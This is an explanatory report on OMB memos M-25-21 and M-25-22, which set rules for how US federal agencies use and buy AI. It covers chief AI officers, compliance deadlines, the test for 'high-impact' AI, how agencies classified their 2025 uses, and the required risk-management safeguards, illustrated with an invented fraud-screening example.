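# OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22: the rules for how US federal agencies use and buy AI

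## What the two memos are, whom they bind and who must carry them out

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 on April 3, 2025. M-25-21, whose title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets the general rules for how US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), and M-25-22 sets the general rules for how they buy it. They replaced two memos that OMB had issued in 2024 under President Biden. M-24-10, issued in March under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covered the use of AI, and M-24-18, issued in September, covered its purchase.

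M-25-21 requires every agency to have a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) and, if it uses AI or expects to, to publish a plan for complying with the memo. Agencies must also apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Most of this structure comes from the Biden-era memo M-24-10, even though President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI at the start of his second term.

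### Why the memos bind agencies but not companies

OMB carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the executive branch. By statute, its deputy director for management coordinates and supervises general management functions across the government, including procurement and information policy. According to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), OMB regularly issues memoranda to set internal policy on technology, and the AI memos are binding guidance of this kind. The paper adds that the memos' effect will depend on how willing each administration is to enforce its own rules, and on pressure from civil society and the public.

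A private company has no such duty to OMB. The memos' requirements apply to a supplier only when an agency turns them into terms the supplier must accept. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), this typically requires a provision in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, or in an agency's own rules.

The memos are also only part of the federal requirements on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance.

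### The laws and orders behind them

The two memos trace back to Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, near the end of his first term. The order set nine principles for federal AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, understandable, regularly monitored and accountable. It also required agencies to list their uses of AI and directed OMB to write policy to put the principles into effect. Neither Biden nor Trump has rescinded it.

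Within weeks, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to write guidance for agencies, with public input, that would address bias and unintended consequences of government AI. The act also requires agencies to file compliance plans every two years until 2036. OMB had still not issued a memo by 2022, when Congress essentially repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act. Congress also told OMB to draw on the principles of Executive Order 13960 and wrote the yearly list of AI uses into law.

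Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was more specific. It directed OMB to set minimum risk management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The White House published a 26-page draft memo two days later, so Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB had started work before the order. OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, and followed it with M-24-18 on September 24.

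When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110. As Brookings noted, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, so M-24-10 and M-24-18 remained in place for the time being. On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave OMB 60 days to revise both memos. OMB issued the new memos ten days after the March 24 deadline.

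### Why OMB revised the old rules instead of abolishing them

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, but not an act of Congress. If OMB had withdrawn M-24-10 without replacing it, OMB would still have had to issue the guidance that the two statutes require, and agencies would still have had to publish lists of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases the reporting duty on the Advancing American AI Act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21. Friedler and Selbst argue that the administration also could not drop civil rights and civil liberties altogether, because the AI in Government Act and Executive Order 13960 both mention them.

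This explains why there had to be a memo. It explains less well why the new memo looks so much like the old one, since the explicit instruction to set minimum practices had come from Biden's order, which no longer applied. Friedler and Selbst offer a structural reason for the similarity. They call the memos "intermediate instruments", meaning documents that stand between high-level principles and an organization's daily work.

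With only a principle such as accountability, they argue, an agency head must guess whom to appoint, what to test and what to report. Writing a separate rule for each use is impossible, because agencies reported more than two thousand uses in 2024, from software at the Interior Department that detects invasive bullfrogs to a model at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that estimates patients' risk of suicide. OMB's one technology office could not oversee them all, and it lacks the medical or policing knowledge to judge them. They conclude that the workable solution is a document that prescribes officials, procedures and reports, and leaves judgments about particular systems to the agencies. OMB can then check that the officials, procedures and reports exist. In their view, an administration of either party needs such a document to have a consistent policy, whatever values the policy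 serves.

The argument shows that some instrument of this kind was necessary, but not that it had to be this one. Friedler and Selbst describe a different design in Canada, where officials fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines which procedures apply. OMB could have switched to something similar. It probably kept the existing design partly for more ordinary reasons, which they also acknowledge. Drafting a memo and taking it through public comment is a lot of work to repeat, and some of the people were the same. Lynne Parker worked on AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Trump, then under Biden, and then under Trump again as the office's principal deputy director. Michael Kratsios, who now directs that office, was chief technology officer in the first Trump administration.

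Friedler worked in the Biden White House, co-wrote its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and contributed to M-24-10, whose "lasting legacy" the article defends, so she is not a detached observer. But others read the text similarly. Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that M-25-21 closely follows the Biden guidance. Langevin (2026) puts more weight on the differences in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists. She reads the new memo as leaving more to each agency's discretion, so that well-funded agencies may build sound safeguards while smaller ones struggle.

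### Which agencies and which AI

M-25-21 applies to agencies as defined in a federal records statute, which include executive departments, military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* gives the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission as examples of independent regulators. Some duties apply only to the "CFO Act agencies", the two dozen or so large departments and agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer.

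The memo covers new and existing AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires, or that someone else operates on its behalf. OMB interprets "AI" broadly. No system is too simple to count, so the logistic regression models with which the VA assesses patients' care needs are inside the definition, while software that only follows rules written by people is outside it. Several activities are exempt:

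- AI that forms a component of a national security system;
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop AI for an agency's own use;
- regulation of how others use AI, and the examination of a company's AI because the company is a target of enforcement;
- the development of tests and standards for general use.

M-25-21 also exempts the Intelligence Community from identifying high-impact AI and applying the minimum safeguards, and exempts both it and the Defense Department from publishing an inventory of their AI uses. The Defense Department remains subject to the safeguards for any AI outside national security systems. M-24-10 already contained most of these limits, but OMB then required yearly totals for uses that agencies left out of their inventories, including those at the Defense Department. The corresponding passage of M-25-21 has no such requirement. National security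 agencies have their own instructions from the president. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the most recent, a memo of June 2026, calls for closer partnerships with AI companies.

### The officials in charge

The central figure is the chief AI officer (CAIO), who advises the head of the agency, promotes the use of AI, maintains the inventory, tracks high-impact uses and oversees compliance with the safeguards. Only the CAIO may waive a safeguard, and that decision cannot be delegated. In a CFO Act agency, the CAIO must belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, or hold an equivalent rank. Elsewhere the minimum is grade 14 of the General Schedule, the civil service pay scale, which is one grade lower than M-24-10 required. The CAIO may also hold another post, such as chief information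 officer, but must have significant expertise in AI.

The CAIO's role has shrunk on paper, from 21 listed duties in M-24-10 to ten in M-25-21. The shorter list omits promoting equity and inclusion in AI governance, conducting risk assessments of the agency's AI applications, and setting up controls to keep the agency from using AI that breaks the rules. Both memos allow the CAIO to hold another post, but M-24-10 required that AI, as distinct from data or IT in general, be a primary role of the CAIO in CFO Act agencies. M-25-21 drops that requirement. It also directs agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept risks.

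A White House fact sheet of April 7, 2025, quoted by MeriTalk, described the new CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". That overstates the change, because CAIOs still oversee compliance and can still grant waivers under M-25-21. At least one department has since widened the waiver power. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now lets its CAIO waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses.

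Each CFO Act agency must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, the CAIO is vice-chair, and its members come from offices such as IT, budget, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights. An existing committee may serve as the board. OMB dropped the earlier rule that the board meet at least twice a year and removed equity from the list of offices with a seat.

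OMB chairs the interagency Chief AI Officer Council, which develops shared templates and technical resources. The council includes the chief AI officers of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. It will end in April 2030, five years after M-25-21 was issued, unless OMB's director extends it.

### The timetable and what agencies did

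OMB set its deadlines in days from April 3, 2025. In calendar dates they are as follows.

| Due | Duty under M-25-21 | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 | Retain or designate a CAIO | All covered agencies |
| July 2, 2025 | Convene an AI governance board | CFO Act agencies |
| July 2, 2025 | Convene the Chief AI Officer Council | OMB |
| September 30, 2025 | Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies |
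| September 30, 2025 | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency neither uses nor expects to use covered AI | All covered agencies |
| December 29, 2025 | Update internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | All covered agencies |
| December 29, 2025 | Adopt a policy on generative AI (a "should", not a "must") | All covered agencies |
| April 3, 2026 | Document the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI | Agencies with such uses, except the Intelligence Community |

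Many agencies had little to do to meet the June deadline, since at least 57 had appointed CAIOs by July 2024. It is hard to establish how many had one in place on June 2, 2025, because AI.gov, a government website, no longer lists them, according to the news site FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. The compliance plans name some of them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had an acting CAIO, and at DHS and the Department of Housing and Urban Development the chief information officer also held the role. Langevin considers such dual roles a weakness, because people who combine AI oversight with unrelated work often have little staff support.

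Agencies only partly met the September deadline. The National Archives had its compliance plan ready on September 18, but when FedScoop checked after the deadline, it found only about 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies, from 22 agencies. It found neither document for nine of the CFO Act agencies. NASA and the Justice Department pointed to the government shutdown, and the Justice and Defense Departments said they would publish later. These figures are a snapshot, and some agencies did publish in October. Late and missing paperwork also predates M-25-21. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that earlier federal AI rules required.

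There is less public evidence about the later deadlines. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, promised in its September plan to issue a new internal AI directive by December 29, 2025. The April 2026 duty is even harder to check from outside, because agencies had to document their safeguards and be ready to report them to OMB but did not have to publish the documents.

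### Whether the memos still apply

As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced either memo. Both were still on OMB's list of memoranda in July 2026, and none of the fifteen memos it had issued since the previous November replaced them. One of the fifteen, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds to M-25-22 by setting extra contract requirements for large language models. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

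M-25-21 appears to remain in use. In August 2026, OPM advised agencies that some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside the category that needs closer risk management (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Environmental Protection Agency's website now describes M-25-21 as a memo about "Chief SI Officers" and SI governance boards, but the cover of a report linked above that description still reads "Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan". Other agencies had kept the old term as of December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).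 The memo takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2018 defense statute, and an executive order cannot change the statute's wording.

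## Deciding whether a use of AI is high-impact

The safeguards in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, so an agency has to classify each use to know whether they apply. The label attaches to a use rather than a product, so the same language model may be high-impact when it helps officials decide asylum claims but not when it drafts a newsletter. To classify a use, officials ask whether it involves AI that the memo covers, whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action has a serious effect on one of six listed interests.

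### The test

Deciding whether the memo covers a system is usually the easy part, because OMB defines AI broadly. The memo applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, so an agency whose case-management system has one predictive feature needs to classify only that feature.

The effect on people or property is also fairly easy to establish. OMB asks whether the decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

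- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information.

Much of what the government does affects at least one of them, so most disagreements are about "a principal basis". M-25-21's list of definitions doesn't include the phrase, but "a" leaves room for more than one principal basis, so an AI-generated score can qualify even if the official also relied on an interview and a medical file.

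Under M-25-21, a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. For example, if an official approves every refusal that a system proposes without opening the file, the refusals still rest on the system's output. But AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), by OPM director Scott Kupor, quotes a footnote in M-25-21 that excludes a use from the definition if the AI's output is not actually a principal basis for the agency's decision.

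In a footnote to M-25-22, the purchasing memo, OMB wrote "the primary basis" where M-25-21 has "a principal basis". The footnote's wording is narrower, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. If a loan officer gave slightly more weight to an applicant's accounts than to an AI-generated risk score, the score could be a principal basis without being the primary one. An agency that followed the footnote might sign a contract without the terms it needs to test and monitor the tool. M-25-21's broader wording should prevail, because M-25-22, as Friedler and Selbst quote it, ties contract terms to the safeguards for high-impact uses "as required under M-25-21".

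### The uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact

OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They fall into six broad groups. Friedler and Selbst point out that the list also gives agencies a common idea of what "high-impact" means.

| Field | Number of categories | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 5 | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control; robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people; attack and active defense; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment whose failure would be dangerous |
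| Health care | 1 | Diagnosis, treatment and patient risk assessment; medical functions of devices; allocation of care under public insurance |
| Law enforcement, immigration and identification | 3 | Identifying suspects, forecasting crime and monitoring social media; risk assessments of foreign nationals; picking people out by their biometrics in public spaces |
| Access and trade controls | 2 | Access to government facilities; enforcement of sanctions and export controls |
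| Benefits and federal jobs | 2 | Eligibility for benefits and loans, fraud detection and penalties; hiring, pay, performance management and dismissal |
| Speech and translation | 2 | Limiting the reach of protected speech; translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency decision |

A use outside the list is still high-impact if it meets the general definition. For listed uses, the presumption covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Read literally, this is circular, because an agency that thinks its tool is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption never applied and that it doesn't have to explain why in writing. OPM is stricter about hiring. Kupor treats résumé screening as presumed high-impact because its output *may* serve as a principal basis, and tells agencies to document any finding that it is not high-impact.

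### Rebutting the presumption

If officials believe a use in a listed category does not meet the definition of high-impact, "an appropriate agency official" must notify the CAIO in writing. M-25-21 does not specify the official's rank or what evidence the notice must contain. The CAIO must track these determinations and give them to OMB on request. The CAIO can reverse a determination at any time, and the use then needs the safeguards. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it, as far as law and government-wide policy allow. An agency with no determinations must say so publicly.

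The procedure in M-24-10 was more demanding. Only the CAIO could make the decision, without delegating it, and needed a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The CAIO then had 30 days to report the decision to OMB, and the agency had to certify every year that the decision was still valid. Under M-25-21, another official can make the initial decision, and the memo does not bar that official from working in the office that wants the tool. The CAIO can reverse the decision, but this is an effective check only if the CAIO has the time and expertise to review it.

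### From two categories to one

M-24-10 divided risky AI into two categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity, with a legal or similarly significant effect on that party's rights, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Rights-impacting AI needed some additional safeguards. M-25-21 has one category, high-impact AI, and one set of safeguards. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the two memos cover largely the same range of AI.

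That fairly describes the definitions, although they no longer include the environment among the protected interests. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact changed more. OMB removed election and voting infrastructure and most uses in education, such as detecting plagiarism, influencing admissions and monitoring students online. It also removed emotion detection, copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, mortgage underwriting, and recommendations about adoption and child custody. The entry on employment now covers only federal jobs.

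Removing a use from the list does not exempt it. A tool that decided who was admitted to a federally run school would still affect access to education, which remains in the definition of high-impact AI. But the agency has to recognize this itself, and no official has to write to the CAIO if it decides the use is not high-impact.

OMB also narrowed the presumption itself, a less visible change that may matter more. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied to AI that an agency used to "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. A tool that strongly influenced hiring was therefore presumed rights-impacting unless the CAIO showed otherwise in a risk assessment. The CAIO could do so because the underlying definition already depended on whether the AI served as "a principal basis" for a decision. In M-25-21, OMB added that phrase to the presumption, so influence alone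 no longer triggers it.

### An example: a tool that recommends job applicants

Suppose a federal agency receives 300 applications for a post and uses a language model to summarize each one and recommend whom to interview. The model is covered AI. Hiring and pre-employment screening are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and the decision affects access to employment. The remaining question is whether the recommendations are a principal basis for choosing whom to interview.

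If the hiring manager interviews the ten people the model recommends and never opens the other files, the model's outputs are clearly a principal basis for the hiring decision, even though the manager formally makes it. If the manager reads all 300 applications and uses the model's summaries only to find passages again, the outputs probably are not a principal basis. Most offices will fall between these two cases. Based only on the text of M-25-21, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact unless an official can document why it is not.

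OPM's memo of August 27, 2026 gives agencies a more permissive starting point. Kupor argues that AI support for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Kupor reasons that the decision is then justified by the official's review rather than by the AI output. Human oversight alone would not be enough, because M-25-21 does not accept it as a reason to exempt a use from high-impact status.

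For a tool that recommends applicants, OPM attaches conditions:

- An authorized official reviews the whole application package, including but not limited to the AI's summary, and judges it against the requirements.
- The official justifies the decision from the underlying record and would reach the same result from the source documents.
- The stated rationale cites specific application material, and the file records the official's own conclusion.

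If the official restates the AI's rationale without checking it, the agency should treat the use as high-impact. It should do the same if nobody can trace the scores back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. An agency that meets the conditions must still send the CAIO a written determination, and OPM supplies model wording for it. Rules on veterans' preference, accessibility and privacy apply either way. OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if they conflict with it.

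Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Alder that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still not count as high-impact. He said summaries and recommendations "pretty logically will have a pretty big bearing on an employment decision", yet the agency would not have to apply the safeguards. He added that the high-impact label does not stop an agency from using a tool, a point Kupor's memo also makes.

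OPM explains its reasoning most plainly in *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, a post published alongside the memo that describes agencies as "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. OPM argues that when an official checks whether someone meets the minimum qualifications, the job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome. AI that highlights the relevant lines supports the decision but is not its basis, as long as the official considers the whole package.

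OPM is asking what justifies a decision, while Anex-Ries is asking what influences it, and the answers can differ. A summary that omits a relevant job may lead an official to reject an applicant, and the official may then write a reasonable-looking justification from the rest of the résumé. M-24-10 called the underlying habit "automation bias" and defined it as favoring automated suggestions too readily and failing to look for contrary information. M-25-21 does not define the term but recognizes that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision.

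OPM's argument is convincing for a tool that highlights lines in a résumé, but less so for one that recommends whom to reject. An official who reads every application in full saves little time with such a tool, and OPM wants agencies to adopt AI partly to reduce the average time to hire to 80 days. For résumé screening, Kupor also asks agencies to check accuracy by sampling, enough "to support the official's reliance" on the output. This is sensible, but it suggests that officials will rely on the AI for at least some files.

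At least one agency had read the standard more strictly. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, labeled its résumé-screening tool high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE deployed the tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July, before OPM issued its memo.

### How agencies classified their uses in 2025

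Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than for 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total includes planned, pilot and retired uses, but not those of the Defense Department or the Intelligence Community. Government Executive (2026) put the number of high-impact uses at 445, or about 12 percent of the total. OMB requires agencies to report these individually.

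In 2024, about 16 percent of uses, or roughly 340, were rights- or safety-impacting. By 2025 the number had risen but the share had fallen, partly because of NASA. Its inventory grew from 18 uses to 425 after it began to include research and development projects, and it labeled only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

The share of AI uses labeled high-impact varies widely between agencies. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* found that it was 59 percent at the VA, 36 percent at the Justice Department, 23 percent at DHS and less than 1 percent at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Commerce Department left the category out of its inventory. The VA had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Some variation is to be expected, since the VA runs hospitals and NASA does a lot of research. But the VA gave the label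 to a tool for summarizing clinical data, while HHS cited the narrow task of extracting data from documents as a reason to withhold it.

Agencies rebutted the presumption for 110 uses. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the combined inventory, told FedScoop that agencies often gave the same reason, that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, and it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover many trivial uses.

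**Health and Human Services.** HHS had the largest inventory of any agency, with nearly 450 uses, and labeled two of them high-impact. Both involve checking identities, in one case those of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children. HHS rebutted the presumption of high impact for 13 others. One of these, a system from the data analytics company Palantir, extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families. HHS had classified it as safety-impacting in 2024. For 2025, it said that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" from scanned notices and that its outputs were not a principal basis for decisions.

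HHS gave nearly the same reason for a tool that processes reports about the safety of children released from its care. A very similar entry in 2024 included recommendations on which reports to handle first, but the 2025 entry does not mention them. If the tool now only extracts data, the explanation is plausible. HHS did not even list as presumed high-impact a planned tool that would "do the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships, which is harder to understand. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. Anex-Ries complained that its justifications were only two sentences long, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether HHS read the definition faithfully or used it to avoid the safeguards.

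**Homeland Security.** Law enforcement was the most common use of AI at DHS in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS had more than 50 high-impact uses by July 2026, when it published a revised inventory. They include Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE uses in immigration work, as FedScoop had reported in January. DHS removed the high-impact label from several other uses in the revision. One was a database of visa applicants that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS said the database works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.

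Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for its determination about a mobile identity tool for travelers, and it deleted what it had previously reported about the safeguards. M-25-21 requires a public summary with a justification for each such determination, so the entry doesn't meet the requirement unless some law or policy prevented disclosure. DHS also moved one use in the other direction, making the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, high-impact.

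Other agencies removed labels around April 3, 2026, the deadline for applying the safeguards. FedScoop reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had removed the high-impact label from an AI-powered records system, and that the Energy Department had reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses. The timing looks convenient, since an agency that removes the label no longer has to either apply the safeguards or stop the use. But a deadline is also an ordinary reason to recheck old entries, and the EPA's change may well have been correct.

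### The Small Business Administration

The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found in an advisory published on September 28, 2026 that the agency had no established process for identifying high-impact uses. The SBA was also late in publishing its first inventory, which came out in March, and GAO (2026) reported that SBA officials could not determine why there had been none before. As of April the agency had paused its use of AI, apart from seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

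The inspector general paid particular attention to a pilot that the SBA had left out of its inventory, a model for detecting fraud in pandemic relief loans. In an advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general concluded that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

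M-25-21 strongly supports the inspector general's position, because its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both loans and the detection of fraudulent use of government services. The managers might have argued that investigators would examine each flagged loan themselves, so the flag was not a principal basis for any action. But under OPM's reading of the presumption, they would have had to make that argument to the CAIO in writing. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

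## Applying the required safeguards, and what happens when they are missing

The SBA's inspector general judged the agency's fraud model to be high-impact. For any high-impact use, an agency must apply seven safeguards, which OMB calls "minimum risk management practices", or stop using the AI. The first two come before deployment, and most of the others continue while the system is in use. OMB wrote "must" in all seven but qualified most of them.

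| Practice | What the agency must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing before deployment | Test the system and plan how to reduce its risks, based on expected real-world outcomes | None |
| 2. AI impact assessment | Complete and document seven parts before deployment | Updates "as appropriate" |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch for changes in the system, its data and its context, and for harm to performance, security or rights | Testing and human review "where feasible" |
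| 4. Operator training | Train, assess and oversee the people who act on the AI's output | The agency decides how often |
| 5. Human oversight | Ensure oversight and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| 6. Human review and appeal | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
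| 7. Public feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use the comments in decisions | "Where appropriate" |

These qualifications matter because M-25-21 does not define them. An agency needs a formal waiver to skip testing, but it can decline to offer an appeal process it considers inappropriate, and the memo does not require it to explain why.

### An invented example: screening claims for fraud

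Suppose an agency buys a model that screens 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. The model catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

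Only about 15 percent of the flagged claims are fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest claims produces more flags than all the fraudulent claims do.

**Testing** would reveal this if the agency used a realistic mix of claims. But if the vendor had tested the model on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, it would have flagged 950, about 95 percent of them correctly. An agency that cannot inspect the model or its data must test it another way, for example by giving the vendor claims whose outcomes the agency already knows and checking the results.

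**The impact assessment** puts the figures in front of the official who decides whether to go ahead. It must cover seven things:

1. The purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process. Here that means how much more fraud the model finds than caseworkers already do.
2. The quality of the data and the model's capability. If the training data came from past investigations, it contains only the fraud that investigators looked for. The agency must also describe any data about legally protected groups.
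3. The potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and any plans to reduce harm. This part would include the 4,950 honest claimants whose payments might be delayed.
4. A schedule and procedures for reassessment, including after significant changes to the system.
5. Costs and any expected savings. At half an hour each, checking 5,850 flags would take 2,925 hours.
6. The results of an independent review.
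7. The signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person who accepts the risk, who can accept it despite objections. OMB encourages agencies to give that responsibility to officials accountable for the program's results. This makes it clear whom to blame if the system fails, but that official may be under pressure to show savings.

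Monitoring matters because error rates can change. If a new claim form raised the share of honest claims flagged from 5 to 8 percent, the model would wrongly flag 7,920 people, nearly 3,000 more than before. Missed fraud is harder to measure because nobody investigates the claims that the model passes, and a random check of 1,000 of them would find only about one that was fraudulent.

**Training** should teach caseworkers that most flags are wrong. For **human oversight**, the agency could require a caseworker to confirm each flag before it stops a payment. As a fail-safe, the agency could ignore the flags and keep paying if their number suddenly jumped. M-24-10 required a fail-safe when immediate human intervention was not practicable. M-25-21 weakens this duty by requiring a fail-safe only when the fail-safe itself is practicable.

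Even if caseworkers cleared nine in ten of the wrong flags, 495 honest claimants would still be treated as fraudsters. **Appeals** could correct those cases one by one, and the agency may use its existing appeal process. **Public feedback** might show what the cases have in common, such as a confusing question on the form. OMB suggests usability tests, surveys, public hearings and requests for comment, but lets the agency choose the method.

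### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions:

- it is limited in scale and duration;
- the CAIO has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

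M-25-21 sets no maximum number of people or months for the exemption. Running the fraud detector at one office for three months would probably qualify, but running it on all 100,000 claims for a year probably would not. The earlier memo, M-24-10, had no comparable exemption. It excluded only AI that an agency was evaluating for a purchase or testing to meet the safeguards, and those exclusions generally did not cover real-world use.

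A waiver exempts a particular AI application from one or more of the practices. The CAIO must find in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This finding must follow a risk assessment of that system in its context. The CAIO cannot delegate the decision and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver. It must also publish a summary with the justification, as far as law and government-wide policy allow.

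M-24-10 allowed waivers on the same two grounds. Some agencies use stricter language in their own plans. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives permits waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

If a high-impact use does not comply and has no exemption or waiver, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The benefits agency could therefore switch off the fraud model and keep processing claims. In the cover memo to M-25-21, OMB adds that agencies must stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

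### Who can enforce the safeguards

Within each agency, the CAIO is mainly responsible for enforcement, oversees compliance and can revoke waivers. OMB can ask for an agency's records at any time. Its budget role also gives it some informal leverage, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for an agency that misses a deadline. OMB also lacks the staff to examine thousands of systems itself.

GAO and the inspectors general can investigate and make recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to switch off a system. In March 2026 GAO found gaps in OMB's guidance on AI and privacy and called on OMB to act, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. In September 2026, more than a year after the deadline for convening an AI governance board, the SBA's inspector general told the agency that it needed one, FedScoop reported.

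M-25-21 gives people affected by an AI system no way to complain to OMB and no right to sue. If the fraud model wrongly flagged a claimant, they would have to rely on the agency's appeal process or on other law, such as the constitutional right to due process.

### What OMB removed and what it kept

OMB kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments, independent review, training and appeals, along with the duty to stop using AI that lacks the required safeguards. Impact assessments must now also include a cost analysis and a signed acceptance of the risk. OMB removed several protections for individuals and groups.

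**Notice.** Under M-24-10, agencies had to tell people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as "deeming a transaction fraudulent", although they could delay the notice during an active investigation. The notice had to explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. Other laws may still require the benefits agency to tell claimants that it has refused them. But M-25-21 does not require it to mention the AI, and claimants who do not know about the model are unlikely to challenge its output.

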